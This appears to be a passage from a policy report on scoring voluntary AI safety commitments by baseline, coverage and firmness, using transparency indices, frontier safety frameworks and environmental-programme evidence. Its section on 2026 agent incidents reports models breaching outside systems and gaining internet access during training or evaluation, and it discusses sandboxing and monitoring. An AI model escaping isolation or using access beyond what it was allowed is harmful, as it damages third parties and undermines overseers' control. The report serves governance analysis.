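Even existing practice is hard to establish from outside the companies. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected much of the relevant evidence. They took the 16 safety and security commitments in the third draft of the EU Code, which developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, and divided them into individual measures. They then searched more than a dozen companies' public documents, including safety frameworks and the model cards that accompany releases, for passages relevant to each measure. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

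This suggests that much of the draft described what parts of the industry already claimed to do. For those companies, a promise to follow the Code might add little to existing practice. But five companies out of more than a dozen are a minority, and the promise could add a lot for the others. The result applies to the third draft, so anyone using it as a baseline for the final Code has to check each measure against the final wording.

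Stelling and colleagues do not present the mapping as a test of legal compliance, and a relevant quotation is weak evidence that a company follows a practice consistently. A framework may describe what a company intends to do, or what it "may" do, and a model card usually covers one model or family of models. Suppose a developer writes in its policy that outside experts test its major releases, but its model cards record such tests for only six of the last ten. If the developer now promises to have outside experts test every major release, the promise exceeds its practice by 40 percentage points, but a scorer who relied on the policy would put the excess at zero.

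Companies across the industry describe risks much more often than they report tests for them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of 13 companies disclosed which risks they had considered when developing their main model. Only four evaluated the risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

A baseline built from public documents can make a company's first public promise to run a test look entirely new, even if the company has run that test for years without mentioning it. It would be better to grade the evidence for each practice on four levels: no evidence, a stated intention, evidence for some models, or evidence for every model in a stated period. Analysts could then report the excess as a range where the grade is low.

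The documents also need to date from well before the commitment, because companies often adapt to a text before it is final. Wan and colleagues point out that Google's latest safety framework mentions harmful manipulation, which the EU Code designates as a systemic risk. If a scorer treated that framework as Google's existing practice, the Code would appear to add nothing on manipulation, even if Google had included the passage because of the Code.

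### Counting newly disclosed information

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to measuring change directly. It scores how much developers disclose about large general-purpose models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators such as whether a developer reveals what it pays the people who prepare its training data. For the first edition, in October 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities searched for public information on ten developers, who scored 37 out of 100 on average.

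Six months later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, applied the same 100 indicators to 14 developers, but asked the companies to submit the information. They also recorded which items had not been public when the process began. On average, a company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. Some of it was too thin to earn a point, so it raised the average score by only 14.2 points, to 58.

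The count of new items is a more useful measure of change than the 21-point rise between the editions, because the rise also reflects a different set of companies and a different way of collecting the information. Without the 14.2 points for new disclosures, the 2024 average would have been about 44, still about 7 points above the first edition's. Some of those 7 points could come from information the researchers missed in 2023. The count of new items avoids this problem by comparing each company with its own public record at the start. One could apply the same method to a safety commitment by recording what was public on the day it was signed and counting only what appeared afterwards.

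However, a newly disclosed practice is not necessarily a new one. The most common topic of new disclosures was the workers who prepare training data, and many of these disclosures came from companies explaining that they used no such workers. These companies' scores rose even though they had not changed how they built their models.

The count also doesn't show what caused the disclosures. Bommasani and colleagues discuss an earlier case in which the cause was clearer. In 2017, researchers found that three commercial face-recognition systems performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, the gaps in those three systems had narrowed considerably, while two systems the researchers had not tested before had gaps about as large as the original ones. This suggests that the first test prompted the improvement.

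The Transparency Index shows no such difference. The six developers scored for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, only a point below the eight also scored in 2023. This is only weak evidence that being scored before made little difference, because the first-time developers had the same chance to disclose new information during the 2024 process.

In the 2025 edition the average fell to 41, close to where it had started. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and introduced 55 new ones, so the fall does not show that companies withdrew most of what they disclosed in 2024. They also scored 13 companies, some for the first time, and only seven submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The reports that the researchers had to compile scored about half as much as those that companies prepared.

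Comparing only the nine companies in both editions removes one of these problems. Seven of the nine scored lower in 2025. Some had actually become less open: AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the size of its training data, and OpenAI no longer named its provider of computing power. But Writer rose from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95 under the new indicators. A forecast based on the rise from 2023 to 2024 would have been badly wrong for most of these companies, which is a reason to distrust a counterfactual that extends a single year's trend.

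Measurements of security for model weights can depend heavily on who asks companies for information. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 White House signatories had published nothing about how they were meeting their commitment to secure model weights, according to Wang and colleagues' study of promise-keeping. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed relevant security measures. The two groups of companies only partly overlap, but Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that their own process prompted, so the companies may have had the same security all along.

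### Comparing signatories with other companies

If a before-and-after comparison shows an improvement, the commitment may not be the cause, because the whole industry may have improved. Difference-in-differences is a standard way to correct for this. It subtracts the change among companies that did not sign from the change among those that did. With S for signatories, N for non-signatories, and 1 and 2 for the periods before and after signature, the estimated effect is:

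(S₂ − S₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

Suppose a group of signatories resembles the developer in the earlier example, and that companies outside the agreement also expand their testing.

| Share of releases fully tested | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 80% | 85% | +5 points |
| Non-signatories | 60% | 65% | +5 points |

The signatories kept their promise of 85 per cent, improved by 5 points and finished 20 points ahead of everyone else. The estimated effect of the commitment is still 5 − 5 = 0, because the others also improved by 5 points. Without the commitment, the signatories would have reached an estimated 80 + 5 = 85 per cent, which is their starting level plus the change among the others.

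This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed. They can start from different levels, as they do here, but they need to be moving in parallel. Several years of earlier data make it possible to check this. The estimate is also less accurate if the commitment influences companies that never signed it. If they copied the signatories' new tests, the calculation would subtract part of the commitment's effect and make it look too small.

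### Evidence from voluntary environmental programmes

Economists have had much better data for such comparisons in pollution control, where many firms joined voluntary programmes, many did not, and American plants had to report their toxic releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory.

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency started its 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by the end of 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. Sam and Innes (2004) describe in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* how more than 1,200 firms joined and pledged reductions beyond those required by law.

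But the agency measured the reductions from 1988, three years before the programme began. A firm that released 100 tonnes in 1988, 70 in 1991 and 50 in 1995 would have met the 50 per cent target, but 30 of the 50 tonnes it cut would have come before the programme began. If it had kept cutting by 10 tonnes a year, it would have reached 30 tonnes by 1995, so the target required a smaller cut than its existing trend. Firms also had other reasons to cut. The public register had brought some of them bad publicity, and mandatory technology standards were due from 2000. Some may have met their targets by recycling more waste, although the programme was meant to stop them producing it.

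American chemical companies set up their own programme, Responsible Care, after the gas disaster at Bhopal in India (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). Its membership codes went beyond government regulation and included pollution prevention. Michael Lenox, who studied the programme with Andrew King, found that members had reduced pollution significantly more slowly than the chemical industry as a whole. He said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the sample covered 1,500 chemical companies and that the researchers had allowed for plant size and product type. He also pointed out that the programme cost members little and had no means of enforcement.

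Allowing for size and product may not be enough, because firms choose whether to join. If firms with a poor reputation were keener to join, members would look worse than non-members even if the programme helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. For each plant, they used characteristics of the firm's other plants as instrumental variables, because these can influence the head office's decision to join but should not directly affect how much that plant pollutes. In an earlier version, from 2010, they found that members did not reduce pollution relative to statistically equivalent non-members.

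The wider literature remains divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) sort the studies of voluntary pollution programmes into three groups:

| Finding | Studies |
|---|---|
| Effective | Khanna and Damon (1999); Bi and Khanna (2012) |
| Ineffective | Gamper-Rabindran (2006); Vidovic and Khanna (2007, 2012) |
| Counter-productive | King and Lenox (2000); Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) |

Some of the disagreement is between studies of different programmes, but economists who examined 33/50 also disagree with each other, even though they had a public register, numerical targets and more than a thousand participants. An improvement among a programme's members is therefore not enough to show that the programme caused it, though the evidence doesn't justify assuming that voluntary programmes have no effect.

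Vidovic and Khanna also describe programmes in which the government offers a reward or makes a threat. In Mexico, firms certified as "clean" could in effect delay inspections and possible fines, while authorities in Japan and Europe could threaten stricter regulation to encourage firms to join. If a government would have legislated had companies refused to sign, the counterfactual includes that law. A pledge to test 85 per cent of releases would have an excess of minus 15 percentage points if it prevented a statute that required companies to test all of them. Someone who believes that the White House commitments delayed legislation should therefore use a higher baseline than someone who thinks Congress would have done nothing.

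### How much of this works for AI

The calculation is easy to apply to AI, but most of the conditions that make it reliable are missing. The most obvious difference is the number of companies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examines accidents at American chemical plants before and after Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, using data on 1,460 facilities owned by 956 firms. By comparison, sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, and sixteen had signed the Seoul commitments when they were announced.

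Even these few companies do not behave independently. Anthropic and OpenAI scored the same on 85 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 Transparency Index. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they face many of the same customers, lawsuits and regulators. Treating them as two independent cases would overstate the evidence.

There is also no suitable comparison group. Most of the leading American developers signed the main commitments, and the companies that didn't tend to be smaller, be based elsewhere or make a different kind of product. Midjourney, an image-generation company, is a poor guide to what OpenAI would have done about biological weapons risks if it hadn't signed. Plants that stayed out of 33/50 still had to report their emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory, but AI has no counterpart to that inventory, so a developer that doesn't sign may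 not publish anything.

Companies that sign a commitment can differ from those that don't even before it has any effect, as the EU Code shows. Its signatories, counting xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher than non-signatories in the 2025 Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues believe that the Code had not yet influenced how much companies disclosed, because it appeared midway through their work and fines had not begun. The gap therefore reflects differences that already existed. Without IBM, which scored 95, the signatories would lead by only about 4 points.

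Difference-in-differences should remove a gap of this kind, and the index makes it possible to try. Of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, seven fully signed the Code, and their scores fell by an average of 2.4 points. AI21 Labs and Meta did not sign, and their scores fell by 9 and 29 points, an average of 19. The estimated effect of the Code is 19 − 2.4, or about 17 points. It would be about 7 points with AI21 Labs as the only comparison, and about 27 with Meta alone. But if Wan and colleagues are right about the timing, the true effect was close to zero. Because the method found a large effect where there was probably none, it cannot be trusted to measure a real one from these few companies.

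Because there are few companies to compare, researchers can instead compare practices within a company. A commitment might cover the security of model weights but not the disclosure of training data. If a signatory then improves its security more than its other practices, and was not already doing so before it signed, the commitment becomes a more plausible explanation. Differences between companies, such as size and culture, do not affect this comparison. It would still mislead if something else, such as a well-publicised theft, made security more urgent at the same time.

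Internal evidence from before the commitment would help more. A hiring plan, a testing budget or a dated release checklist can show what a developer was already going to do, and the developer could give these to a regulator or an auditor without publishing them. Without such evidence, a scorer can still report two figures, the excess over existing practice and the excess over the earlier trend. For the developer that promised to test 85 per cent of its releases, those figures are 5 percentage points and zero. The scorer should also note that a sudden change in competition or regulation could put the true value outside the range between them.

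## Which risks, models and kinds of deployment are covered

Coverage is the range of risks, models, deployment modes and stages of development that a commitment applies to, regardless of how demanding the commitment is. For example, a company's promise of outside testing for every model it releases does not cover models that only its own staff use.

One can set out coverage as a grid, with a row for each risk and a column for each deployment mode, meaning the way in which a company uses or releases a model. Five rows are enough for most safety frameworks:

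- biological and chemical weapons;
- cyberattack;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model;
- automated AI research, in which models greatly speed up the development of more capable models;
- manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people.

The columns are internal use, hosted access (customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers), agents with tools (customers let a model run code or use websites over many steps) and downloadable weights. A cell is filled if the commitment requires an action such as testing there. Each action needs its own grid, because a company might protect the weights of a model it never tests.

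Let R be the set of relevant cells, meaning the combinations of risk and deployment mode that can arise for the developer. Let P be the cells that the promise fills and B the cells that the baseline already fills. Then:

- coverage = |P ∩ R| / |R|;
- incremental coverage = |(P \ B) ∩ R| / |R|, which counts only cells that the baseline left empty.

Suppose a developer must already test its hosted models and agents for biological and cyber risks, and test for loss of control in internal use. It now pledges to test for all three risks before any external release, including a release of weights.

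| Risk | Internal use | Hosted access | Agents with tools | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Empty | Baseline and pledge | Baseline and pledge | Pledge only |
| Cyberattack | Empty | Baseline and pledge | Baseline and pledge | Pledge only |
| Loss of control | Baseline only | Pledge only | Pledge only | Pledge only |
| Automated AI research | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
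| Manipulation | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The pledge fills nine of the 20 cells, so its coverage is 45 per cent. The baseline already filled four of those nine, so the pledge's incremental coverage is 5/20, or 25 per cent. Half the grid is still empty after the pledge, including the bottom two rows.

Model scope and stage of development are further axes. If the developer sold both flagship and smaller models but the pledge applied only to the flagships, the assessor would need a second grid for the smaller models. The pledge would fill no cells in that second grid, so incremental coverage would fall to 5 of 40 cells, or 12.5 per cent. Two classes of model and two stages of development would produce 80 cells, so it is more practical to split the grid only where the commitment or the baseline treats models or stages differently.

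### Which risks the frameworks include

METR published the latest version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in December 2025. It lists the threats in each of twelve company frameworks, which fall into the five rows as follows:

| Risk | Number of frameworks | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere's |
| Cyberattack | 10 | All except Cohere's and Naver's |
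| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Loss of control, including misalignment and self-replication | 4 | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |

Some of these entries depend on judgement. Cohere's framework includes malware, which could raise the cyber total to 11. Anthropic's framework counts towards that total, although at the time the company had only promised to investigate the risk and had set no threshold for it.

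The counts also go out of date quickly. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to the document METR compared, adds loss of control to cyber, chemical and biological risks. Anthropic's current threshold table includes misaligned AI but not cyberattacks. These two revisions alone would raise the loss-of-control count to six and lower the cyber count to nine.

An assessor has to set the risk categories for the comparison before reading the frameworks, because companies group risks differently. METR listed five domains for Google DeepMind, with misalignment and machine-learning research listed separately. The company then merged those two in version 3.1 of its framework, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Counting the company's own headings would show a fall from five domains to four, although the new version still addresses both risks.

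Companies give several reasons for leaving a risk out or treating it more lightly. Anthropic said in its earlier policy that the right threshold and safeguards for cyber operations were still unclear, and that defensive uses of the same abilities might make stricter safeguards unnecessary. In its earlier framework, Meta treated automated AI research as something that could increase other dangerous abilities, so it considered this research in its evaluations but didn't list it as a separate threat.

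Within its broader weapons category, OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats. It argues that nuclear weapons require classified knowledge, scarce material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This is a reason to expect less from a company's own tests, but it is not a commitment on nuclear risk. OpenAI could still promise to give a government laboratory access to its models.

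OpenAI argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. An influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and repeated posts, which a test of the model alone can't reproduce. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company removed persuasion from its voluntary framework. It accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argues that this would not be enough against the extreme abilities described in the framework's first version. It also argues that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. Both arguments can be right if the grid records each kind of action separately. The entry for manipulation might then be empty under pre-release tests and filled under monitoring.

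Whether a commitment counts as new also depends on the baseline. If OpenAI restored manipulation to its voluntary framework, the commitment would look new compared with the previous version of that framework. But it would add little to what the company already has to do, because OpenAI's governance framework, its compliance document for the EU Code, already includes manipulation. OpenAI also calls its current approach to the risk "exploratory". If an assessor counts that approach as coverage, a later promise of rigorous tests would add no coverage, and only a measure of depth would capture its value.

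### From internal use to downloadable weights

Company frameworks differ more in how they treat deployment modes than in the risks they name. The table compares Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) with the frameworks of Meta and Anthropic, and adds limited release to selected users as a fifth mode.

| Mode | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Requires safeguards for "high-risk" internal deployment, but only against misalignment and automated-research risks | Regular assessments of catastrophic risk, with summaries for authorities "as appropriate" | Published risk reports cover internal models if their misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed those in earlier reports |
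| Hosted access | Assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model | Public report for each release | Risk reports every three to six months cover all publicly deployed models |
| Agents with tools | Evaluations aim to use suitable tools and supporting software | New report if added tools or agent software materially increase relevant abilities | Same as hosted access; internal models doing large-scale autonomous research are always in scope |
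| Downloadable weights | The usual security requirement can give way if the company judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks | Public report for each open release, and an update if a closed model becomes open | Does not apply while the company keeps its weights closed |
| Limited release | The company may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, for example to a few trusted testers | Preliminary assessment before a trial with a limited share of users, if the model is likely to be more capable than earlier ones | Depends on whether the release counts as public deployment |

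Meta's framework distinguishes the most deployment modes. Meta asks staff to plan for internal, limited, controlled, closed or open deployment before they assess a model, and applies its standards to both open and closed releases. A scorer can therefore fill in most of the grid directly from the text. Google DeepMind's framework requires more interpretation because the same model can need safeguards in one mode and be exempt in another.

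The rules for internal use concentrate on what a model might do by itself. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse, such as help with a weapon, only for external deployment. This makes sense if employees are much less likely than the public to misuse a model, but employees may also have access to versions with fewer restrictions. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, all developers show that even malicious insiders with full access could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. However, Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, so they do not count as a commitment on internal misuse.

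Limited release is easy to overlook because it falls between internal and public use. Google DeepMind's exemption for trusted testers can apply even to a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds, if an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk. A promise to assess every model before anyone outside the company uses it would therefore add a cell, even though the company already assesses models before wider release.

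OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and its rules depend on the level of danger as well as the kind of deployment. In the passages that METR quotes, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment and security controls during development, while one with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to deploy it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell what the framework requires for a particular risk and kind of deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, concludes only that High cyber capability probably also requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model internally on a large scale.

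### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic later found that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluation (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*; Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI model still in training gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

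These incidents are a useful test of coverage because the danger arose while developers were training or testing the models. A grid with columns only for deployment modes has no cell for such incidents. Adding a column for training and testing would expand the invented developer's grid from 20 cells to 25. The pledge fills none of the five new cells, so coverage would fall from 45 to 36 per cent and incremental coverage from 25 to 20 per cent.

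The developer's pledge to run tests before release does not fill the new column, because those tests check whether the model could cause harm after release. The new column covers harm during the tests themselves, which requires different measures, such as isolating the model and monitoring what it does. An assessor should therefore classify a promise by when the harm could occur rather than by when the company acts.

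Existing commitments covered this stage unevenly. The White House red-teaming commitment applied only to major public releases, and the one on unreleased weights concerned theft, so neither covered the incidents. The Seoul commitment to assess risks during training applied only "as appropriate", so it counts as partial coverage at best.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework went further, with a rule for Critical models that clearly covered development. But OpenAI determined only on 7 August, after the Hugging Face breach, that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. The breach involved a different model. For High models, the framework required "appropriate security controls" during development. These could include keeping the model away from outside systems, but OpenAI could decide whether they did.

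OpenAI's governance framework, published two months before the Hugging Face breach, was more specific. Its security measures included running models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and restricting their outgoing connections by default. In a grid for isolation, the cell for training and testing was therefore filled, at least nominally, but the breach still happened. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that the company should not rely on sandboxes alone.

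OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run that used tools. In August it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. This change did not prevent another breach in September.

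Other companies' frameworks have similar limits. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misalignment for external and high-risk internal deployment, but not for "further development", so a model that escaped during training could fall outside that rule. Anthropic's risk reports must cover certain internally deployed models, but a model undergoing evaluation may not count as deployed. Anthropic also plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, which would cover training directly, but it lists this plan among its measures for AI that can automate the work of large research teams.

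By November, OpenAI had divided its safeguards into separate stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also said that frontier training should have no live internet access. These changes alter the baseline for any later pledge. If OpenAI promised a government in December 2026 to monitor every training run that uses tools, the promise would fill few cells that its existing practice had not already filled, whereas in June it would have filled a cell that was partly empty.

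### Cells that do not apply

According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models closed, while Meta has released some of its models openly. If the invented developer never released weights, its grid would have 15 relevant cells. The pledge would fill six of them, but the baseline already fills four of those, so incremental coverage would be 2/15, or 13 per cent, compared with 25 per cent on the full grid. Most of the apparent gain on the full grid would come from promises about releasing weights, which this developer does not do.

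A company can change its release policy, so the assessor needs a rule for deciding which cells apply. One reasonable rule is to include every mode that the company used or had announced by the date of the commitment, and to list the excluded cells beside the score. If a closed developer later decides to release weights, its earlier promise about them becomes relevant, and the assessor can recalculate coverage from the date of that decision.

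### Broad phrases

A single general phrase can appear to fill a whole row. Google DeepMind's framework calls for safety and security mitigations "throughout the lifecycle of our models", including during training. It covers four domains: weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, and machine-learning research merged with misalignment. Across three stages (development, internal deployment and external deployment), that makes 12 cells in the grid for safeguards on a model's behaviour, and the phrase would fill all of them.

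Under the detailed rules, the company makes its decision to proceed depend on such safeguards only for external deployment in the three kinds of misuse, which fills three cells. The merged domain adds one cell for external deployment and a partial one for internal deployment, which is covered only in high-risk cases. The total is four or five cells, depending on how the partial one is counted, or 33 to 42 per cent instead of 100.

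When detailed rules narrow a general statement, the score should follow the detailed rules. This may underestimate what a company does. Google DeepMind, for example, notes that its other safety practices can lead to stricter measures than its framework requires. But a commitment should receive credit only for what it obliges the company to do. If the text has no detailed rules, the assessor can report two figures, one that fills cells based on the general statement and one that leaves them empty.

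### Models "more powerful than" the current best

Many commitments define their scope by comparing a model with others. The White House and Seoul commitments used different comparisons, and the choice of comparison can change coverage more than the list of risks does. Suppose that when a developer signs, the best model in the industry scores 100 on some measure of capability and the developer's own best scores 90. The developer then releases four models while the rest of the industry also improves.

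| Release | Developer's model | Best rival model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 115 | 120 |
| 4 | 135 | 130 |

A promise that applies to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time of each release covers only the fourth of the developer's four releases. If it also applies to models that match the best, it covers the second and fourth. If it compares models with the industry's best at the date of signature, it covers every release except the first, and if it compares each model with the developer's own previous best, it covers all four. A promise to test for the same risks could therefore have a model coverage of 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, depending on the comparison.

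A comparison with the developer's own models has a different weakness if the new model must be "significantly" more capable. A company could release a series of slightly better models, none significantly more capable than the last. Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic reduce this problem by comparing at least some new models with the last one they assessed or reported on, rather than the last one they released. Small gains then add up until they require a new assessment, although each company still decides when a change is large enough.

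### Unequal risks

The simple measure counts a cell for biological weapons the same as one for manipulation, although the harms may differ greatly. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than the other weapons risks in its framework. To reflect such judgements, an assessor can weight each cell, then divide the total weight of the newly filled cells by that of all relevant cells.

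Suppose one row of the invented developer's original grid counts four times as much as each of the others. The total weight is then 4 × 4 + 16 × 1 = 32. If the heavier row is loss of control, its three new cells contribute 12 and the other two new cells contribute one each, so incremental coverage rises from 25 to 44 per cent. If the heavier row is manipulation, which the pledge does not address, incremental coverage falls to 16 per cent. If it is biological and chemical weapons, incremental coverage stays at 25 per cent.

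Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much more dangerous one row's risk is than another's, and an assessor who chose the weights after reading a pledge could make that pledge look generous or empty. Assessors should therefore publish the weights before they start, and report the unweighted result alongside the weighted one. Publishing the grid also helps, because a reader who worries mainly about loss of control can check that row without accepting anyone's weights.

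## How firmly and precisely a commitment binds

A filled cell in a coverage grid shows that a commitment requires some action there, but not how much. "We will carry out appropriate tests for biological misuse" and "We will run these five tests and will not release a model that fails any of them" fill the same cell. Depth captures the difference between them, and it has three parts:

- firmness: whether the developer undertakes to act ("will"), states an aim, or keeps its options open ("may");
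- precision: whether an outsider who knew the facts could tell if the developer had kept the promise;
- stringency: how demanding the required action is.

Whether the outsider can find out the facts is a matter of verification, so a precise promise may still be hard to check.

In international relations, *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) draws similar distinctions, describing how law-like an international agreement is by its obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how far the rules legally bind the parties, precision is how unambiguously they define the required conduct, and delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply them. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues deliberately leave out stringency, because a non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty.

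Precision means the same for AI commitments as for treaties. Firmness corresponds only loosely to obligation, since Abbott and colleagues mean legal obligation and most voluntary commitments create little of it. But companies and governments use many of the same techniques to vary how firmly a text binds them:

| Technique | International agreement | AI commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty | The archives of a diplomatic mission are inviolable at all times | Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months |
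| Contingent duty | Countries limit greenhouse gases after considering their own priorities | The Seoul signatories assess risks during training "as appropriate" |
| Escape clause | A state may leave an arms control treaty if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests | A developer may lower its safeguards if competitors lack them |
| Exhortation | Members of the International Monetary Fund "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies | The White House signatories work towards sharing information about risks |
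| Denial of any binding intent | The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 | Anthropic's roadmap goals are "not hard commitments" |

An escape clause weakens a promise more when the party invoking it also decides whether it applies. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict some rights in an emergency, but a court supervises them. A state that leaves an arms control treaty usually judges for itself whether the escape clause applies.

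A precise rule can require less than a vague one. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below normal. An instruction to drive slowly would bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would change nothing. But vagueness usually favours whoever has to comply, because without a court the parties interpret the rule themselves. The Seoul signatories, for example, decide for themselves whether they have adequately mitigated a severe risk.

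### A four-step scale

Abbott and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to score treaties on a four-point scale of "concreteness", whose author did not explain what the four points meant. A scale for AI commitments is only useful if two people can apply it and get the same answer, so each step needs a definition:

| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No undertaking | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |
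| 1/3 | An aim or belief | Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a material risk to public safety |
| 2/3 | A firm undertaking without a testable standard | Meta reduces risk to "moderate levels", which it does not define |
| 1 | A firm undertaking with a testable standard | Naver evaluates its models every three months, or when their performance increases sixfold |

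The examples come from frameworks that the research organisation SaferAI examined in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Some of the companies have since revised their frameworks.

The scale covers firmness and precision but leaves out stringency. Suppose developer A promises not to release a model if testers defeat its safeguards in more than 50 per cent of attempts, while developer B only aims not to release one if testers succeed in more than 1 per cent. If testers succeed in 60 per cent of attempts, A must withhold its model, but B can release its own without breaking a promise. A therefore scores 1 and B scores 1/3, even though B's threshold is stricter.

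That order correctly reflects how firmly the two promises bind, but A's threshold is so lax that A could release a model whose safeguards fail in 49 per cent of attempts. If testers already get past A's safeguards in only 10 per cent of attempts, its promise requires no improvement and rules out only a very large decline. An assessor should therefore report the threshold next to the score.

OpenAI and xAI are a real example that is nearly as awkward to compare. OpenAI committed to halting further development at its Critical thresholds, but its definition of severe harm requires thousands of casualties or enormous economic damage. xAI set a much stricter limit for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but said only that it "may" shut a system down.

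Scores on this scale can be compared with a baseline clause by clause. California already requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, which scores 1. A promise to review them every six months also scores 1, so it exceeds the law only in stringency, not in firmness or precision. California requires developers only to describe their approach to outside testing, so the legal baseline for carrying out such tests is 0. A promise that outside experts will test every major release would add at most one point.

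A precise aim gets no more credit on this scale than a vague one. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method was to match everything found by participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic also specified the test, a report comparing the two sets of findings. It completed the goal on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal still scores 1/3, because Anthropic could have missed it without breaking a promise. Scoring firmness and precision separately would show the goal's precision, but every clause would need two numbers.

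The equal steps between scores are also a convention. Suppose one commitment has three clauses that each score 2/3 because they are firm but untestable, and another has two clauses that score 1 and one that scores 0. Both average 2/3. If the assessor decides that a firm but untestable clause should score only 1/2, the first average falls to 1/2 while the second stays the same. Before publishing a ranking, assessors should check whether changes of this size would alter it.

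### Grading whole frameworks

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade frameworks when only four companies had published one. Their rubric has seven criteria in three groups:

- effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (credibility), and whether it allows for uncertainty (robustness);
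- adherence: how feasible the commitments are, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the responsible staff have enough resources and independence;
- assurance: how transparent the framework is, and whether third parties scrutinise it.

Twenty-one indicators, such as whether the framework has safety margins and whether anyone monitors compliance, make the criteria more concrete. Graders give each criterion one of six grades, from A to F. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the effort clearly matches the stakes, while an F means almost every part needs work. The graders could be experts answering a survey, auditors with access to confidential information, or participants in a Delphi study, in which experts grade a framework, discuss each other's reasons and revise their grades.

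Graders assess precision under transparency, asking whether the commitments are unambiguous and complete enough for a third party to implement. Firmness has no indicator of its own. A stricter commitment can raise a developer's grade on one criterion and lower it on another. If a developer promised not to train any new model until it could prove the model safe, its credibility grade might rise, but its feasibility grade would fall because nobody yet knows how to produce such a proof.

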